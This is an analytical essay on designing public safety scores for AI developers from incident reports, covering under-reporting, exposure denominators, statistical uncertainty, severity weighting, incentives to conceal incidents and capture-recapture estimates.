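| Incidents reported | 36 (90% of those noticed) | 7.5 (50% of those noticed) |
| Reported incidents per million hours | 0.36 | 0.15 |

B's agents cause incidents twice as often as A's, but B can expect to file only seven or eight reports, compared with A's 36. Dividing by exposure, the usual correction, still ranks B as safer, because its reported rate is less than half of A's. The ranking is wrong because A reports 72% of its incidents (80% × 90%), while B reports only 15%.

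In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) prefer trends to absolute numbers because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. But the bias may change. If B improved its monitoring and noticed 60% of its incidents instead of 30%, its expected reports would double to 15, and it would seem twice as dangerous as before.

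Nobody knows what share of their incidents real AI developers detect, but it is clearly below 100%. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), and its offline monitoring doesn't cover all of its internal use.

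### Choosing the denominator

An agency could measure exposure in users, conversations, tasks or agent-hours, and its choice could change how developers rank. American aviation has the same problem with runway incursions, which occur when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Officials report them per million take-offs and landings. But student pilots' practice makes up more of the traffic at some airports than at others, and *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) points out that ignoring such differences can move an airport several places in a ranking without changing the national rate.

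*Compared to What?* (2026) tested code that language models had written to set up servers and other computing resources. It found that ranking the models by security flaws per resource, instead of total flaws, completely reversed the order. Phi3 had the fewest flaws in total but the most per resource. The most capable set-up looked worst by total flaws simply because it wrote the most code.

Suppose two developers are equally safe. Both have 0.1 incidents per million hours when their agents work in closed environments and 2 per million when the agents can use the open internet. The first developer does 90 million hours of closed work and 10 million of open work, so it has 29 incidents. The second splits its 100 million hours equally and has 105. A single rate would make the second developer look more than three times as dangerous because it does more of the risky work. An agency should therefore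 publish separate rates for different kinds of work. This would also make it harder for a developer to improve its rate by running thousands of harmless agents in the background.

The developer usually holds the exposure data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with self-driving cars. Researchers compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. They needed Waymo's own records because the public crash reports don't give the miles driven, but Waymo had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't reject such studies, but they want companies to disclose their methods and outsiders to repeat the work where possible.

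Recorded AI incidents are rising, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) found that AI use is growing substantially faster, so incidents per use may be falling. This is only weak evidence that AI is getting safer, because the incident figures mix actual harm with attempts that companies stopped, and they leave out unreported incidents.

### Small numbers

Serious incidents are rare, so luck strongly affects the count. Suppose one developer has four in a year and another, with the same exposure, has eight. Statisticians often model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which assumes events happen independently at a steady average rate. The exact 95% interval, roughly the range of averages compatible with the count, is 1.1 to 10.2 for four events and 3.5 to 15.8 for eight.

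These intervals overlap widely. Overlap alone doesn't show that a difference is due to chance, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive here. If two equally safe developers had 12 incidents between them, the split would be 8 to 4 or more uneven about 39% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one developer was twice as dangerous as the other, an agency would need about 23 incidents at the safer developer and 46 at the other. A year with no serious incidents is also weak evidence of safety, because the interval for zero events extends to about 3.7.

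Incidents also tend to cluster, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The 19 visa applications in August were hardly independent. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, a 2026 statistical study of incidents involving language models, uses a different distribution because real incident counts vary more than the Poisson model allows. If the variance is four times what the Poisson model assumes, the interval should be about twice as wide.

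An interval accounts for chance but not for incidents that a developer missed or hid. If B files eight reports, the Poisson interval for its rate is 0.07 to 0.32 per million hours, well below its true rate of 1.

### Weighting by severity

A plain count of incidents gives a false tip that a spam filter caught the same weight as a death. It also depends on what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because some were composite accounts covering many people.

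The best-known severity scale is the nuclear industry's International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. Chernobyl was a level 7. The scale covers harm to people and the environment, failures of radiation barriers inside a plant, and failures of safety measures that hurt nobody. A 1989 fire at the Vandellos plant in Spain got a level 3 because it knocked out safety systems, although it did not directly affect people or the environment.

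An AI scale could work similarly, and its top levels would rightly count for far more than the bottom ones. But a tenfold scale gives great power to whoever assigns the levels. Suppose an agency gives 10 points to a level 1 incident, 100 to a level 2 and 1,000 to a level 3. One developer has four level 2 incidents, for 400 points. Another has five level 1 incidents and one that experts disagree about. The second developer ranks first with 150 points if that incident is called a level 2, but last with 1,050 if it is called a level 3.

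Disagreements about severity would be common. Experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot study disagreed about it, probably in part because the incident reports were incomplete. Nuclear ratings have also changed after the event. Officials first rated the 2011 Fukushima disaster level 5, then raised it to 7, a hundredfold increase in severity, when they combined the events at three reactors into one.

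In 2002, nuclear industry representatives told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that unclear criteria could give a minor fuel failure too high a rating and damage public confidence (NRC, 2002). AI developers would probably object more strongly if a rating decided their place in a public ranking.

Even without disputes, one disaster can dominate a weighted total. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated that Fukushima caused nearly 60% of the damage from 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. They also found that its severity level would have to be between 10 and 11 to match the damage, but the scale stops at 7. A weighted total for AI developers would mostly show which one had the worst incident. An agency would do better to publish the number of incidents at each severity level and mark the disputed ones.

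### When it pays to report

A developer that cares only about cost will report an incident if:

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being caught

Suppose a developer loses 10 units by reporting an incident and 40 if caught hiding it. At a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss from hiding it is 8, so the developer hides it. At 30%, the expected loss is 12, so the developer reports it. The break-even point is 25%. Safe harbours can reduce the loss from reporting, while audits and protected logs can raise the chance of discovery.

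A badly designed score encourages developers to hide incidents. Suppose each incident that becomes public costs a developer 5 in lost business, whether the developer reported it or someone else exposed it. Reporting now costs 15. At a 30% chance of discovery, hiding has an expected cost of 30% of 45, or 13.5. A developer that used to report now saves money by hiding, which makes the public record worse.

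The agency can prevent this by counting a hidden incident more heavily than a reported one. If a hidden incident costs the developer 20 in lost business instead of 5, the expected cost of hiding is 30% of 60, or 18, and reporting is cheaper again. The fourfold difference restores the original 25% threshold. If discovery were less likely, the difference would have to be larger.

Developers can also avoid looking for incidents. If the penalty is only 20 when outsiders find an incident the developer didn't know about, the expected penalty at a 30% chance of discovery is 6, which is less than the penalty of 10 for reporting it. A developer that doesn't look also saves the cost of monitoring. An incident that outsiders find should therefore count about the same whether or not the developer says it knew. This is harsh on a developer that searched carefully and missed something, so the agency could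 reduce the weight for developers whose monitoring had passed an audit.

Nobody has measured these costs for AI developers, and companies consider more than cost. Engineers want to fix faults, and some managers would report out of conscience. The calculation is most useful for checking whether a proposed score would push an undecided company toward or away from reporting.

### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

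Since the detection and reporting rates are unknown, an agency needs another way to estimate how many incidents are missing from the reports. One method, capture-recapture, estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. The Danish biologist Carl Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

Suppose developer A has 50 incidents and reports 36 of them. Outsiders, such as victims and researchers, find 10 of A's incidents, and 7 of those are among the 36. A therefore seems to report about 70% of its incidents, which suggests a total of 36 × 10 ÷ 7, or about 51. The two lists together contain 39 different incidents, so by this estimate about 12 are on neither list. A version of the formula for small samples gives almost exactly 50, with a 95% interval from 39, the number already known, to about 65.

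The method has worked well on real data. In *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022) applied it to deaths at work in Norway between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246. When the researchers combined four registers, they found 246 deaths. The exact match is partly luck, since another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265, and all four may have missed some deaths. Employers had a legal duty to report these deaths, yet the inspectorate had recorded only 70% of those the researchers found.

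AI incidents would be much harder to estimate this way. Norway's registers shared 98 deaths and used personal identity numbers, which made matching easy. AI incidents have no common ID number, and the lists would be short, so one match can change the estimate greatly. If only two of the ten outside finds had been among A's reports, the estimate would have been 180, and with one it would have been 360.

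Estimates based on overlap are least reliable for the developers that report least. B has 50 incidents and reports eight of them, or about 15%. If outsiders find ten of B's incidents, one or two of those will probably be among the eight. An overlap of one gives an estimate of 80 incidents and an overlap of two gives 40, so a single match would determine whether B appeared to have more incidents than A or fewer.

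The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning an incident on one is no more or less likely to be on the other. Tips from outsiders break this assumption. Suppose A learned of three of the seven shared incidents only because victims complained to it. Without those complaints, A would have reported 33 incidents, four of them on both lists, and the estimate would have been about 83. The complaints lower it to 51, which makes A look more thorough than it is.

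Developer announcements cause the same problem in reverse. The Hugging Face breach should count as an outside find because the victim's security team caught it, but the false murder tip should not, because the Philadelphia police learned about it from Anthropic.

Researchers can't always detect dependence between lists from the data. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) used three lists to estimate how many people in England had a serious drug problem. The lists came from treatment services, police arrest records and probation services, and these agencies often refer people to each other. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. With only two lists, researchers have even less information to test whether the lists are independent.

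*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A Chinese developer might therefore have too few incidents found by outsiders for any estimate. Dramatic incidents are also easier for everyone to notice, which increases the overlap between sources and makes the estimated total too low.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the approach on a related problem, using several incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. In the main live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, excluding another 23 that Theodoro set aside for technical problems. The estimate relied on comparing the activity logs with a record of the system's final state. With the activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of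 the 277 runs.

In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose one-fifth more of the actions that the final-state record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time, yet it was hardly wider than before, so a user would have had no warning.

The second list should therefore come from a different kind of evidence, such as victims' network records. The research lab Transluce used public traces that the developer did not control, and *Deviant Machines* reports that this moved the date of the earliest known agent activity back from May to March. An agency could use the estimates to choose which developers to audit, but they are too fragile to be part of a score.

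### An illustrative score

The example score below uses invented figures, and no government publishes anything like it. It lists its parts separately, without a total. Developer B has filed eight reports. Outsiders have found ten of its incidents, and B had reported one of them.

| Part | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm per million agent-hours (95% interval) | 0.04 (0.01–0.10) | 0.08 (0.02–0.20) |
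| Typical time from event to discovery | 4 days | 45 days |
| Reports that were on time and complete | 33 of 36 | 5 of 8 |
| Known incidents that the developer found itself | 36 of 39 | 8 of 17 |
| Fixes due that an outsider has confirmed | 31 of 35 | 6 of 14 |
| Near misses reported (no penalty) | 420 | 15 |

**Serious harm.** Both developers had four incidents that did serious harm, but B had half the exposure, so its rate is twice A's. The uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the agency should not rank the two on this rate. The agency should count these incidents from every source, including victims and hospitals, so that a developer can't improve its rate by not reporting them.

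Timeliness and completeness figures reward a developer for finding incidents quickly and reporting them properly, however many it has. The agency should treat the latest figures as provisional, because without a correction for delayed records, the most recent quarter would nearly always look the safest. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that incident records can lag days to months behind the events, and it uses past delays to estimate how many records are still to come.

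**Finding its own incidents.** A found 92% of its known incidents itself, and B found 47%. An incident that a developer learned about from an outsider shouldn't count as its own find, even if the developer then reported it promptly. A developer that nobody investigates would score 100%, so the agency should publish the number of incidents outsiders found beside the score.

A developer would get credit for a completed fix only after an outside engineer had confirmed it, for example by repeating the task that went wrong. The agency would also have to agree to the deadline in advance, because otherwise developers could promise only the easy repairs.

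A near miss should not lower any part of the score. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm, so counting them would most penalize the developers that monitor most thoroughly. B's count of 15 near misses looks suspiciously low for the amount of work it does, so an agency might reasonably audit B first.

Vague definitions would make it easy to pass off real incidents as near misses. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited unclear rules on reporting safety defects by denying that the defects existed or had anything to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for the same issues investigators had identified. Auditors should therefore check a random sample of reported near misses and reclassify any that did harm.

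### Running the score

A separate statistical body with legal access to the reports would be a more credible scorer than the office that receives them, because poor figures could embarrass that office. The state would have to fund the body, perhaps through a charge on all large developers, because if it depended on voluntary payments from developers, it could lose funding by giving them bad scores. Legislators in New York and Illinois would also have to change the confidentiality rules.

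Auditors should be independent of both the developer and the people who calculate the score. Besides checking reports against logs, they could plant harmless test incidents in a developer's systems and count how many the developer notices. If it caught 16 out of 20, its detection rate would be around 80%, at least for incidents of that kind. The formula includes this rate, and there are few other ways to measure it directly.

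Developers need a way to appeal, since a wrong classification could drive customers away. On the nuclear scale, officials can issue a provisional rating and explain any later change. Similarly, the AI body could publish a disputed incident at once, show the score under both classifications and let a separate panel decide within, say, 60 days. Having dedicated staff handle appeals would leave inspectors free to focus on the worst performers.

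Disputes about exposure will be harder to settle. A developer might claim 100 million agent-hours when an auditor can confirm only 60 million. Thirty incidents would then give a rate of 0.3 per million agent-hours on the developer's figure and 0.5 on the auditor's. The auditor could compare the claim with billing records and computing use, and the body could publish both rates until the dispute was settled.

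Mengesha and colleagues recommend publishing no rate when the highest plausible estimate is more than 100 times the lowest. The published entry should then give the reason, such as "developer refused access to usage data", because readers could assume from a blank space that the figures were just late.

### The case against a single grade

Many readers will want one letter or number, like the overall grades in the existing AI safety indexes. Whoever produces one must decide how many late reports are as bad as one injury. Suppose developer A scores 90 for harm and 50 for reporting, and developer B scores 60 and 85. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, by 72.5 to 70. If harm counts for 60%, A scores higher, by 74 to 70. Both weightings are defensible, and data can't show which is right.

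A single grade also lets good reporting offset dangerous behaviour. A developer whose agents injured people could raise its grade by filing perfect reports. The agency could limit this by capping the overall grade of any developer with a high rate of serious harm, but the cap would then depend on the figure that chance affects most.

The best argument for a single grade is that people use it. Few customers will study six rows of figures, and if the agency publishes only those figures, a newspaper will probably combine them using its own weights. The agency could reduce that risk by providing a tool that lets buyers set the weights themselves. A hospital might give the most weight to serious harm, while a bank might give the most to fast reporting. Both would also see how easily the ranking changes with the weights.

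The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) goes further and opposes using its scale for comparisons at all. Its leaflet says there are too few events at level 2 and above to compare countries, and countries report minor events too differently. The IAEA's *The INES Scale* adds that the rating method has changed over time, so some past events might get a different rating today. All these objections apply to AI, where there are even fewer developers to compare and rating methods barely exist.

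They apply much less to the parts of the score about reporting. An agency can use dates and records to check whether a developer filed on time, gave the required facts and repaired the fault, and every incident, however minor, adds evidence. The agency could publish those parts first and add harm rates once it has several years of audited exposure data.
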